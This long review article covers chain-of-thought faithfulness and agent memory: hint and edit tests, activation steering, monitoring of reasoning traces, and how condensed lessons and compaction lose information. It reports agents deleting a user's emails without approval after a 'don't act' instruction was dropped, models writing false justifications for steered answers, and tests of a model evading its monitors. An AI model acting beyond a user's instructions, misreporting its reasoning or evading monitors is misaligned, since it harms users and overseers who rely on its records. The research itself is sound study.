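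For Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the changed step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Without any changes, the model's accuracy was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively. Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps matter more when the task is harder for the model. The school maths problems had received a different kind of edit from the others, a numerical change, so Jia and Mu also tested that edit on a harder set of arithmetic problems, where the wrong step carried through to the answer 64.5% of the time.

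A right answer after such an edit is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored its written reasoning or may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu asked a judge model to separate these cases, but the share classed as ignoring the text ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions. The counts of wrong answers did not depend on those instructions. Jia and Mu also point out that the test measures whether the text constrains the answer, and a text can do that without describing what happened inside the model.

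A model can also follow reasoning that it doesn't need. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 20% of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On one task, spotting anachronisms, writing out the reasoning had done little for overall accuracy, yet every model changed more than half its answers when its reasoning was replaced with reasoning for the opposite answer. A false record could therefore influence a model even on a task where its own reasoning made little difference.

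In agent tasks too, swapping in reasoning from another situation can change the action, according to *Computation, Not Memory* and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) instead checked whether each part of an agent's output followed from the part before. Poker agents wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to justify staying in, a rule for using these numbers and a decision, and then acted.

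Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision only 0.7% of the time. When Wang instead searched the agent's free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent rate was 26.4%, because the agent often mentioned several options before choosing one. Both rates are weak evidence about whether the trace is faithful. The agent stated its decision just before acting, so its statement and action would probably match however it had reached the decision.

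The agent's decisions did not always follow from its written reasoning. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed about 17%, and wrote down a rule under which it should raise. It then only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". About a third of the errors that Wang could classify were of this kind, and nearly all of these were too cautious. When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, the rate of such errors fell by about half. The trace from that hand is inconsistent, but it may still be faithful, because it includes the hesitation that apparently overrode the rule.

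### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Researchers can also look inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Cox and colleagues recorded these at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They grouped 500 examples by the model's eventual answer and subtracted one group's average from the other's:

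$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The result $w$ is a direction in activation space. Each new question's score was the cosine similarity between its activations and $w$, the same measure that memory systems use for retrieval. A higher score predicted "yes".

They rated the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Every model scored above 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sports questions and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems, where reasoning generally helped accuracy most. The models probably worked out more of the logic answers while writing their reasoning.

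An answer can be predictable from a model's activations even if the model has not settled on it. Suppose a sentence has Julius Caesar checking his phone. If the model recognises that the phone is out of place, its activations will predict the answer, and honest reasoning about the phone would reach the same one. Cox and colleagues think that $w$ represents general concepts such as "impossible" rather than a stored answer as such.

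They therefore tested whether $w$ affects the answer. While the model wrote its reasoning and answer, they added a multiple of $w$ to its activations $x$ at one layer:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Pushing along $w$ changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than an equally large push in a random direction perpendicular to $w$. In the reasoning for the wrong answers, the models sometimes invented facts. To justify a "yes" on one sports question, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the models stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

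The researchers kept pushing the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have influenced the answer directly. That could explain a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasoning, but not the basketball claim, which came earlier and supported the wrong answer. The experiment shows that a model can write a plausible case for a conclusion it reached some other way, but not how often models do this when nobody interferes. The models had at most 9 billion parameters. When Cox and colleagues tried a reasoning model, they had some success predicting its answers but little success changing them.

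Reasoning models' activations can still show early signs of an influence. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), who used activations to predict whether a model would use a hint. Their predictions from before the model had written anything were as good as those of a language model that read the whole trace.

### Unfaithful but still informative

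METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that a reasoning trace can be useful even if it is incomplete. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) proposes treating the trace as a scratchpad. If a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, the trace should contain some of the reasoning the task required, whether or not the model describes its motives honestly.

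To test this, METR gave models maths problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decode, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Since the models couldn't solve the problems unaided, a correct answer meant that they had used the clue. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

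This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. The trace passes METR's standard because it includes all the steps, even though the story about the dream is false. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the traces, without seeing the prompts, and decide whether the model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Despite this high accuracy, it could still produce many false alarms where misbehaviour is rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, it would flag nearly all 10, along with about 38 of the 990 that didn't.

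The result also depends on the task. Solving a hard maths problem usually requires a lot of written work, so an answer without it looks suspicious. A comparison of five cable prices fits in one sentence, which the shopping agent can write without having compared anything. METR's results are reassuring about traces of long calculations or complicated plans, but less so about quick choices, and an agent may make dozens of those in a single task.

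The two sides of this debate disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues also want developers to keep using traces for monitoring, but they object to treating a trace as an explanation without further checks. They found that about 21.7% of a sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought did this.

Traces may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall, but concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts also worry about Astra's design, which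 reportedly uses looped transformers, networks that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. They fear that other companies will take the technique further and build models whose reasoning people can't read.

### What a text-only record cannot recover

*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents can store unfaithful reasoning in memory if they have no way to check it before acting. Storage then makes the problem harder to correct. For example, two shopping agents could buy the same cable and write the same sentence about comparing prices, when one compared them and the other took the top result. If the software saves only the text, the two records are identical. No later reader, including the agent itself, can tell from the record or a summary of it whether the agent compared prices.

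A developer who wants to investigate a decision later therefore needs more than the reasoning. If the software also saved the page of search results, the full prompt (including any retrieved memories) and the exact model version, the developer could shuffle the results and run the decision again. A rerun gives good evidence of what the agent tends to do in that situation, but it doesn't prove what caused one particular purchase. It is also possible only while the provider keeps the same model available.

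## What is lost when reasoning is condensed and rewritten?

Few researchers check condensed lessons against the trajectories they came from, although anyone who kept the trajectories can do so. Most compare how many tasks an agent completes with the lessons to how many it completes with the original trajectories or with no memory. If the agent completes fewer tasks with the lessons than with the trajectories, the model probably lost or distorted something useful when it wrote the lessons, but the score alone doesn't show what.

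### One pass, groups or a stream

A model can condense the same experience in several ways. Suppose a shopping agent has bought ten cables, ten chargers and ten shirts. In one-pass consolidation, the model reads all thirty trajectories together and writes one set of lessons. In grouped consolidation, it reads the trajectories for each product separately and writes a set of lessons for each. In streamed consolidation, the trajectories arrive one or a few at a time, and the model revises its lessons after each arrival. By the end, it may be editing text it has already edited 29 times. An agent in daily use is closest to the streamed case, since it keeps gaining new experience.

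In 2026, a team of researchers compared these methods, mainly on ARC-AGI Stream, a testbed they built. It uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle combines one of six ways of choosing shapes with one of seven operations. For example, the rule might be to recolour the largest shape, or to shift the shapes inside a rectangular frame sideways. The model answers by writing a short program, which the software runs on test grids. Because the researchers generated the puzzles, they know which rule each lesson ought to describe.

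The model managed two stores, one for past puzzles with their solutions (episodes) and one for written lessons. It could keep an episode, delete it, or consolidate several episodes into a lesson. In some runs it chose freely among these actions. In others it had to consolidate every round, and no episodes carried over to the next.

### Puzzles the model could already solve

One test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The researchers supplied a correct program with each puzzle, so the model never had to learn from its own mistakes. It solved 18 of the 19 with lessons from a single pass over the whole set, but only 10 (52.6%) with lessons from streaming the same puzzles. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles, but the body gives roughly 54% as the share it solved, and the count of 10 agrees with the body.

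Luck can strongly affect the result of a single run on 19 puzzles. Over ten repeats of the test, the model averaged 70.0% with batched consolidation and 55.8% with streaming. This gap is too large to be noise, but it is only about a third of the gap in the original run.

They also tried a larger set, made up of all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least five of ten runs without memory.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
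|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one pass through the stream | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one pass, the average success rate had hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 never solved a third of the puzzles. It must therefore have become more reliable on the other 22, solving them about 83% of the time. The lessons seem to have helped with some kinds of puzzle and led the model away from the right answer on others. Chance is unlikely to explain the failures, because a model that solves a puzzle half the time would fail ten attempts in a row only about 0.1% of the time.

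The table also gives reason to doubt the perfect starting score in the 19-puzzle test. If every puzzle in the larger set had a success rate of at least 50% and the average was 58.5%, GPT-5.4 can have solved at most five of them in every one of the ten runs. The larger set presumably includes the original 19, so the model would have missed some of those on a second attempt even without memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) controls for this by rerunning the agent without memory and counting how many solved tasks it now fails. Existing memory methods did about as badly as this rerun, or worse. Batched and streamed lessons were tested on the same puzzles, so the comparison between them is safer evidence than the fall from 100%.

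### Which step does the damage?

Streaming could harm a store of lessons in three ways. The model may lose information when it first condenses an episode. The earlier lessons in its prompt may bias how it reads new episodes. It may also damage good lessons by rewriting them. To separate these effects, the ARC-AGI Stream team gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order, one at a time, and varied what it could do with the lessons it had already written.

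| What the model could do with earlier lessons | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Read and rewrite them (the default) | 43.2% |
| Read them, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Read them, add new ones and delete old ones | 64.0% |
| Add new ones without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| No lessons, only the puzzles and their correct programs | 76.6% |

The model scored 38.6% without any memory, so 400 rounds of rewriting left it little better off than storing nothing. The researchers call rewriting the most damaging step, but their figures show that bias from earlier lessons did about as much harm. Forbidding rewriting but allowing deletion raised the score 20.8 points over the default, and hiding the old lessons raised it 20 points over the version that could read them and only add new ones. The three middle rows have no error bars, so small differences between them mean little.

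Hiding the old lessons isn't a practical remedy. The model has no way to avoid repeating lessons it can't see, and when puzzles arrived eight at a time, the hidden store grew until it no longer fit in the context window. Accuracy in those runs was also slightly lower than with visible lessons, so seeing the earlier text helps somewhat when updates are less frequent.

One lesson about frames shows how rewriting can lose useful instructions. In the first version, the solver was to keep the shapes inside the frame and, in some puzzles, mirror each one from left to right, using a formula for each cell's position. A later version left out mirroring and suggested recolouring the shapes. The last version replaced recolouring with shifting. Each version is clear and sensible, but someone with only the last one couldn't know that the inner shapes might need mirroring, or that the model had once written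 down how to do it.

### Wrong groups, lost conditions and narrow practice

According to the researchers, the lessons are faulty because the model groups unlike experiences together, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fits its lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples.

In one lesson about frame puzzles, the model wrongly combined parts of three puzzle families. It correctly wrote that the solver should keep the shapes inside the frame and erase the rest. It then added that the solver should look outside the frame for a shape matching one inside, and mark the centre of the inner shape with the outer one's colour. No puzzle in the collection worked like this. The model often merged different kinds of puzzle when it had to write lessons after every eight examples. When it was free to choose, it eventually built a clean store of episodes covering all six families, but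 this took 568 examples.

Rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, and this is easiest to see in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Some chores require the agent to examine an object under a desk lamp, and an early memory entry recommended the lamp only for those. After 200 rounds of rewriting, 21 of the 38 entries opened with the advice to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", although only 8 of the 48 test chores involved looking at something in the light. The memory had also lost the practical tip that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. A mid-sized open model completed 41 of the 48 chores with the original lessons, 22 with the rewritten ones and 19 with no memory. Part of the decline may be due to the change of writer, because GPT-5.4 wrote the original lessons and a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano,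 revised them.

The votes in ExpeL, which are meant to track how valuable a rule is, can hide this kind of loss. ExpeL adds a vote for an edit and doesn't reset the count when the edit changes the rule's subject. One rule began as specific advice for tasks that involve examining one object with the help of another. After 200 rounds of edits, its slot in the list held advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which applies to almost any task. The slot had 99 votes, most of them added when it held different advice.

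Narrow practice produced the clearest failure. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4's store contained one lesson, which was to find the frame, keep only the shapes inside it and hollow them out. The researchers gave it a new puzzle that required erasing every shape of a certain colour. Without memory, the model wrote a program that passed all ten tests. With the lesson in its prompt, it treated the shape it should have erased as a frame, looked for shapes to hollow out inside it, and returned an empty grid, passing none of the tests. Lessons from ALFWorld could be even narrower, such as one that depended on a vase having been moved to a desk and ended with taking the vase from the desk.

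Some lessons had no basis in the puzzles. In one run, the researchers added failed attempts to the record, expecting the model to use them to discard bad advice. Instead, GPT-5.4 treated a recurring line of faulty code as a deliberate rule. Two of the five lessons in the final store were about straightening the strokes of "glyphs", a kind of puzzle that wasn't in the collection. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how such a rule can also shape the agent's later attempts, and how a model may then write the rule into memory again from those attempts.

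These examples are direct evidence of how accurate the records are, because readers can compare the lessons with the puzzles they came from. But the researchers picked them as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such faults are. The accuracy figures cover far more cases, but they measure how useful the records are. The vase lesson might describe its trajectory perfectly and still not help with other chores, so a drop in the score is only indirect evidence that the records are inaccurate.

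Fewer studies count faulty lessons. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, researchers compared a shared set of lessons that a model revised across 15 tasks with lessons it wrote from scratch for each task. A judge model flagged overly general lessons about five times as often in the shared set. One lesson recommended a lighter, a fire source or an oven for changing a substance's state, although some of the tasks were about freezing.

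### Online shopping and stronger models

The researchers also tested seven published memory systems on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With GPT-5.4-mini, scores after 400 steps were 6.4 to 21.1 points below each system's peak. With Claude Sonnet 5, the declines ranged from 0 to 7.6 points. The smaller declines are weak evidence that the memory got worse, because a peak is the best of several noisy measurements and the last measurement will usually be lower anyway.

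A more informative test removed one of eight short procedures that a model had written from 128 successful purchases. Under that procedure, if the first page of results has no plausible match, the agent should keep going to the next page until a suitable item appears. The procedure doesn't define "suitable" or set a stopping point. With all eight procedures in its prompt, GPT-5.4-mini bought exactly the right product in 7 of 50 sessions and turned the page 421 times. Without the faulty procedure, it succeeded in 14 sessions and turned the page 181 times. Each condition was run only once, but GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern, going from 18 successes to 23. The model wrote the faulty procedure in one pass through successful purchases, so neither failed purchases nor repeated rewriting was needed to produce it.

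Stronger models may be better at maintaining their own notes. To test this, the researchers ran four of them as agents that could freely inspect, revise and delete what they had stored. The scores are out of 50 puzzles.

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 |

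All four models declined from their best score. Compared with their scores without memory, Claude Sonnet 5 finished four puzzles higher, GLM 5.2 finished level, and the other two finished five lower. GPT-5.5 never gained more than one puzzle from memory.

Prompt length does not explain the decline well. When the researchers padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), GPT-5.4 lost only 3.6 points. They also ran an automatic search for a better prompt to use with a badly degraded store, which raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The gain came largely because the prompt it found instructed the model to treat the stored lessons as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning.

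### Keeping the original records

The simplest remedy is to keep the episodes. When GPT-5.4 could choose whether to consolidate its episodes into lessons, it kept most of the episodes and wrote few lessons. Agents with this freedom were reportedly about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate every time. The model kept nearly all of this gain when it could read only its episodes, but it did no better than with no memory when it could read only its lessons.

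In ALFWorld, a log of past attempts also worked better than written lessons. GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of the chores without memory, 91.1% with the log, and 75.3% with the best of the three lesson-writing systems compared. The logs weren't strictly raw, because GPT-5.4 had first condensed each attempt into a structured summary, which the agent then read. The result therefore supports keeping a separate record of every episode and not changing it afterwards, but it doesn't show that the agent needs the full original text. The evidence for that comes from the ARC-AGI puzzles, where the agent read the actual programs.

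An agent can't read an ever-growing history, so the researchers want consolidation to be selective and delayed, with the trajectories behind each lesson still recoverable. Waiting does seem to help. When the model had to consolidate, it reached 59.0% with 32 puzzles per update and 43.2% when it updated after every puzzle, both well short of the 76.6% it reached by reading the original solutions. Discarding episodes also lowered performance. When the researchers cut the ALFWorld log to 16 records, success fell from 91.1% to 76.8%, hardly better than with the best set of lessons.

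The context window limits only what the agent reads at once, and disk space is cheap. The software can save every trajectory, put short lessons in the prompt, and let the agent look up the original when a lesson seems doubtful. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* tests such a system, WikiTrace, which links each lesson to the run it came from so that the agent can check the lesson and correct it. Agents failed with memory on some tasks they reliably solved without it, which showed the need for such checks. In 52% of those failures, the agent had followed a particular memory item, usually a wrong one.

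WikiTrace raised average performance by 10.7 points over having no memory and by 3.2 points over the same lessons without links, so most of the gain came from the lessons. It also reduced the rate of failures on tasks the agent would otherwise have solved from 6.5% to 4.5%.

### Comparing summaries with their originals

A few researchers have measured record accuracy directly. In *TRUSTMEM* (2026), a verifier compares the memory store before and after each update to check for omitted important information, corrupted existing entries and unsupported additions. The system then trains a model to prefer updates with fewer errors. It made 40.1% fewer omissions, 79.1% fewer corruptions and 50.0% fewer unsupported additions than the strongest rival on each measure. These figures are relative, so they don't show how many errors remained.

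Most of the other direct tests concern compaction, the summarising of long conversations. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a user's side constraints, which are instructions about how to carry out a task. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction and a message telling it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had omitted the constraint and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

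In a larger test, they inserted constraints into long conversations and found that, on average, only 17% of the summaries still contained them. Many of these conversations were stitched together from separate ones, which may have made a single instruction unusually easy to lose. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints when they came from real software requests and the agent had worked under them from the start. Retention was much higher for shorter histories, at about 90% in one set of 10,000-token conversations.

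In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found similar losses with frontier models on much longer tasks. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program by studying its behaviour. It was given three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

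These losses barely affected test scores for the models with the largest context windows. Salle and colleagues explain that the goal of a benchmark task stays fixed and the agent's work is saved on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary omits by rereading its files. But it can't recover a user's rule that appeared only in the conversation. A task score can stay level while the record gets worse, which is another reason to treat such scores as indirect evidence.

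Summaries can also lose an agent's reasons and doubts. Suppose a coding agent rejects a simple design because it would fail with large files. The finished code shows which design the agent chose, but perhaps not why it rejected the other. If the summary omits the reason, the agent might return to the simple design in a later step. Few studies seem to have tested how often summaries keep such reasons and doubts. The closest figure from Wang and colleagues is for instructions about how the agent should reach an answer or action, which every summarising method kept less often than any other type.

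Salle and colleagues tested summaries made without access to the agent's reasoning. Before each compaction, they removed the agent's earlier reasoning from the history, leaving only the messages and tool calls to summarise. On tasks that involved reproducing machine-learning papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. The test covered only three papers, with two runs of each, so it is hard to say why the models differed. GPT-5.4's reasoning probably contained something that later steps needed, but the test doesn't show whether an ordinary summary would have recorded it correctly.

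Storing important text separately can help if the software can identify it. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any constraints into a list, and attach the list to the summary. More than 90% of the constraints then survived. This method wouldn't preserve the agent's own reasons, because the small model reads only the user's messages. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to disk before each compaction and included its location in the summary, but none of the models did measurably better.

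A summary can also change a reason instead of dropping it. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an agent's memories in ALFWorld through repeated consolidation. In early episodes, the agent searched for an apple and a potato and ran out of moves without finding either. In later episodes, it found objects of both kinds and completed related tasks. The stored account was then revised to attribute the early failures to the number of moves that searching takes. This may well be a better explanation than any the agent could have given at the time, but it draws on later events, and the model later used it when consolidating further searches.

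## Do agents act on what their stored lessons say?

Zhao and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested whether agents use their stored lessons by changing the records in four memory systems and rerunning the tasks. Altering stored trajectories usually made agents perform worse, but altering stored lessons left their performance about the same. The researchers conclude that agents often disregard or misread lessons. However, they mostly measured whether the agents succeeded, and an agent can act differently and still get the same result.

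### How to alter a record

An intervention on the lessons replaces the last term in Zhao and colleagues' formula for an agent's output:

$$y' = \pi_\theta\big([x;\, M^{\text{raw}}(x);\, \tilde{M}^{\text{cond}}(x)]\big)$$

Here $\tilde{M}^{\text{cond}}$ is the altered version of the lessons, while the task and the trajectories stay the same. To see how much the new output $y'$ differed from the original, the researchers mostly compared average success over a set of tasks.

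One of their examples comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent has to find out why the wife of a Russian grand duke died. Its prompt contains a trajectory from an earlier question, in which the agent looked up two men and correctly answered which of them died first. It also contains two lessons about confusing search results, one of which recommends looking up a person's exact name.

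| Record | Alteration | What the agent reads in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Empty | Only the heading that introduces the examples |
| Trajectory | Shuffle | The same steps in random order, starting with the message that the answer is correct |
| Trajectory | Irrelevant | A question about where Clara Novello's father was born, searches for two mathematicians, and the answer "yes" |
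| Lessons | Empty | Only the heading that introduces the lessons |
| Lessons | Corrupt | The same lessons with a few words missing or replaced by error markers |
| Lessons | Irrelevant | "Literature contains various genres and styles", and a similar remark about art |
| Lessons | Filler | Rows of punctuation marks |

The researchers didn't shuffle the lessons, because a list of tips is in no particular order. They also ran each agent with a whole section removed, including its heading, which matters for one of the systems.

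### Results in four memory systems

The tests covered ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, a system in which a team of agents shares one memory store.

| System and backbone | Tasks | Effect of altering trajectories | Effect of altering lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL, GPT-4o | Wikipedia questions, household chores, online shopping | Large drops on most tasks | Little or none |
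| Dynamic Cheatsheet, GPT-4o | Competition maths, Game of 24, science and engineering questions | Clear drops overall | Usually small, but similar to that of trajectories on the science and engineering questions |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Four kinds of website in WebArena | No trajectories in the prompt | Removal lowers success, but other changes barely do |
| G-Memory, GPT-4o-mini | Household chores, fact-checking | Clear drops on chores, smaller ones on fact-checking | Slight |

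The gap is clearest in a further test of G-Memory, which used a larger backbone, Qwen3-235B-A22B, on the 134 household chores of ALFWorld. With its records intact, the team completed 78.4% of the chores. Replacing a set of curated example trajectories with irrelevant ones reduced that to 47.8%, a loss of 41 chores. Replacing the lessons with filler reduced it to 77.6%, a loss of one chore.

People had chosen those curated trajectories beforehand, so the large drop isn't evidence of how an agent uses its own past. G-Memory also stores trajectories that the agents produce, and emptying those lowered performance by only 6.8 points. An agent's own trajectories can help more than this. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, agents that reread their own successful attempts went from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld.

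Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models completed more tasks, but models of every size reacted much more to altered trajectories than to altered lessons. They report the same pattern in the conference version of the paper, which covers 13 backbones, three more than the February preprint.

### The presence of a lesson and its content

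ReasoningBank's prompts contain no trajectories that could overshadow the lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of website, but the agent did about as well with corrupted lessons, irrelevant ones or rows of punctuation as with the real ones, and sometimes slightly better. Two Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern.

To make sense of this, one can split the effect of a lesson into the part that comes from what it says and the part that comes from having something in its place. If $S$ is the success rate under each condition, then

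$$S_{\text{lesson}} - S_{\text{none}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{lesson}} - S_{\text{filler}})}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{filler}} - S_{\text{none}})}_{\text{presence}}$$

If an agent completes 40% of its tasks with no lessons, 48% with filler text in their place and 50% with real lessons, the lessons raise success by 10 percentage points, but their content accounts for only 2 of those points. A developer who tested the agent only with and without lessons would attribute the whole gain to their content.

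It's not obvious why punctuation would help an agent use a website. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent responds to superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. Another possible explanation is that ReasoningBank requires the agent to discuss the stored items before each action, so an agent with only punctuation to discuss may still think about its next step. Removing the memory section but keeping an instruction to deliberate could test this.

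These tests could also have missed small effects of the lessons' content. On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of about 5 points. Ouyang and colleagues originally reported a gain of 10.7 points from lessons. If content accounted for a third of that gain, or about 3.6 points, its effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Other researchers have given agents irrelevant memories as a placebo and found no general benefit. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, used a short passage about someone's mother cooking dumplings and a cat on a sofa. Three models each made 444 attempts with this passage, and their success rates were 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points lower than without memory. These differences were all within the range of chance, so the passage produced none of the gains that came from relevant experience.

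*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) studied which news outlets agents cite, using a memory about houseplants as a control. Across six models, the houseplant memory made no detectable difference. Memories that expressed a preference for certain outlets, a Republican identity or distrust of the media did shift citations compared with the houseplant memory, so their content mattered. One model, Fable, included right-leaning outlets 20 points more often after reading about houseplants, but this may be due to chance, because the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number.

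Content also mattered in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), which trained agents to save notes before their context was cleared mid-task. Erasing the notes lowered success by 14.1 points on average, and replacing them with notes of the same length from another task lowered it by 11.5. If the other task's notes serve as the filler in the formula, content accounts for 11.5 points and presence for 2.6. The split is approximate because the wrong notes can also mislead an agent. The agent had no other way to recall the progress recorded in its notes, so it needed them more than it would need general advice from an old task.

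### Alterations that an agent can see through

A comparison between trajectories and lessons is fair only if the researchers damaged both to a similar degree, and in the HotpotQA example they did not. The irrelevant trajectory shows an agent looking up mathematicians to find out where a singer's father was born, then answering "yes". An agent that imitates this will do badly. The irrelevant lesson is a remark about literary genres, which gives the agent nothing to imitate. Part of the drop with irrelevant trajectories may therefore come from following a bad example. Bad examples can't explain the whole gap, since emptying the trajectories caused similarly severe declines.

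The corrupted lessons were hardly damaged. Zhao and colleagues say the corruption can reverse causes and effects or replace verbs, but in their example error markers replace only a few words, and it is still clear that the agent should look up the exact name. An agent that followed this advice perfectly would score as well as before, so the test would count it as insensitive to the lesson.

A better test would use a fluent lesson with wrong advice. For the shopping agent, the test might replace "Compare prices first" with "Choose the most expensive item". If the agent still bought the cheapest cable, it would be much harder to argue that it had followed its memory.

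*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) gives some reason to expect that plausible errors have more effect than obvious junk. It tested an agent that condenses its history into a text memory of limited size. Changing details in 40% of the turns lowered the agent's later recall by 17 points. Random text in 40% of the turns made no difference, although it affected just as many turns that contained answers. A model can presumably recognise and ignore random text, but it has no similar way to spot a wrong name or number. The study used only three histories and tested recall of facts, so the result may not apply to advice.

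*Experience Rot* (2026) found that a plausible one-step change to an example altered what most agents did. Agents read a history of an earlier task, written by the researchers, and then did a similar task. When the history included a step in which the agent read back what it had just saved to confirm it, agents made the same check after their first change in 84% of runs, compared with 17% when the history left that step out.

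Agents made the check in 30% of runs when they had done the earlier task themselves. Results from histories that researchers wrote may therefore be weak evidence of how agents use their own histories.

*AhaBench* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison for lessons than any of these. It would compare outcomes on the same tasks when the model is given each rule or unrelated, shuffled or incorrect text of the same length. A model that responds only to the text's length or position would do equally well with all four.

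### Vague or misleading lessons

One of the three reasons Zhao and colleagues give for the weak effect of lessons is that the lessons are too general or poorly matched to the task. They looked at WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures by whether the agent drifted from the user's goal, relied on wrong assumptions about the website, or jumped to a conclusion.

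| Backbone and type of website | Drifted from the goal | Wrong assumptions | Jumped to a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shopping | 45.2% | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, store management | 40.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Reddit | 26.7% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, maps | 18.8% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, shopping | 79.2% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, store management | 75.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
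| Qwen3-32B, Reddit | 61.9% | 9.5% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, maps | 74.1% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The two Qwen3 models mostly drifted from the goal. The smaller one, Qwen3-14B, did so at rates between 60.9% and 86.7%. Gemini's failures were more evenly spread.

One example shows how a lesson can lead to failure. A user wanted the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent with lessons typed the name into the search box and saw no Anker products on the page. Citing a stored item about incomplete search results, it told the user there didn't seem to be any. Without lessons, the agent pressed Enter after typing and found several chargers, priced from $8.99 to $59.99.

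This case counts against the claim that agents disregard their lessons, because an agent misled by a lesson has acted on it. The citation alone doesn't prove that the agent did so, but its next action fits the advice it cited. Deleting only that lesson and rerunning the task could confirm the influence.

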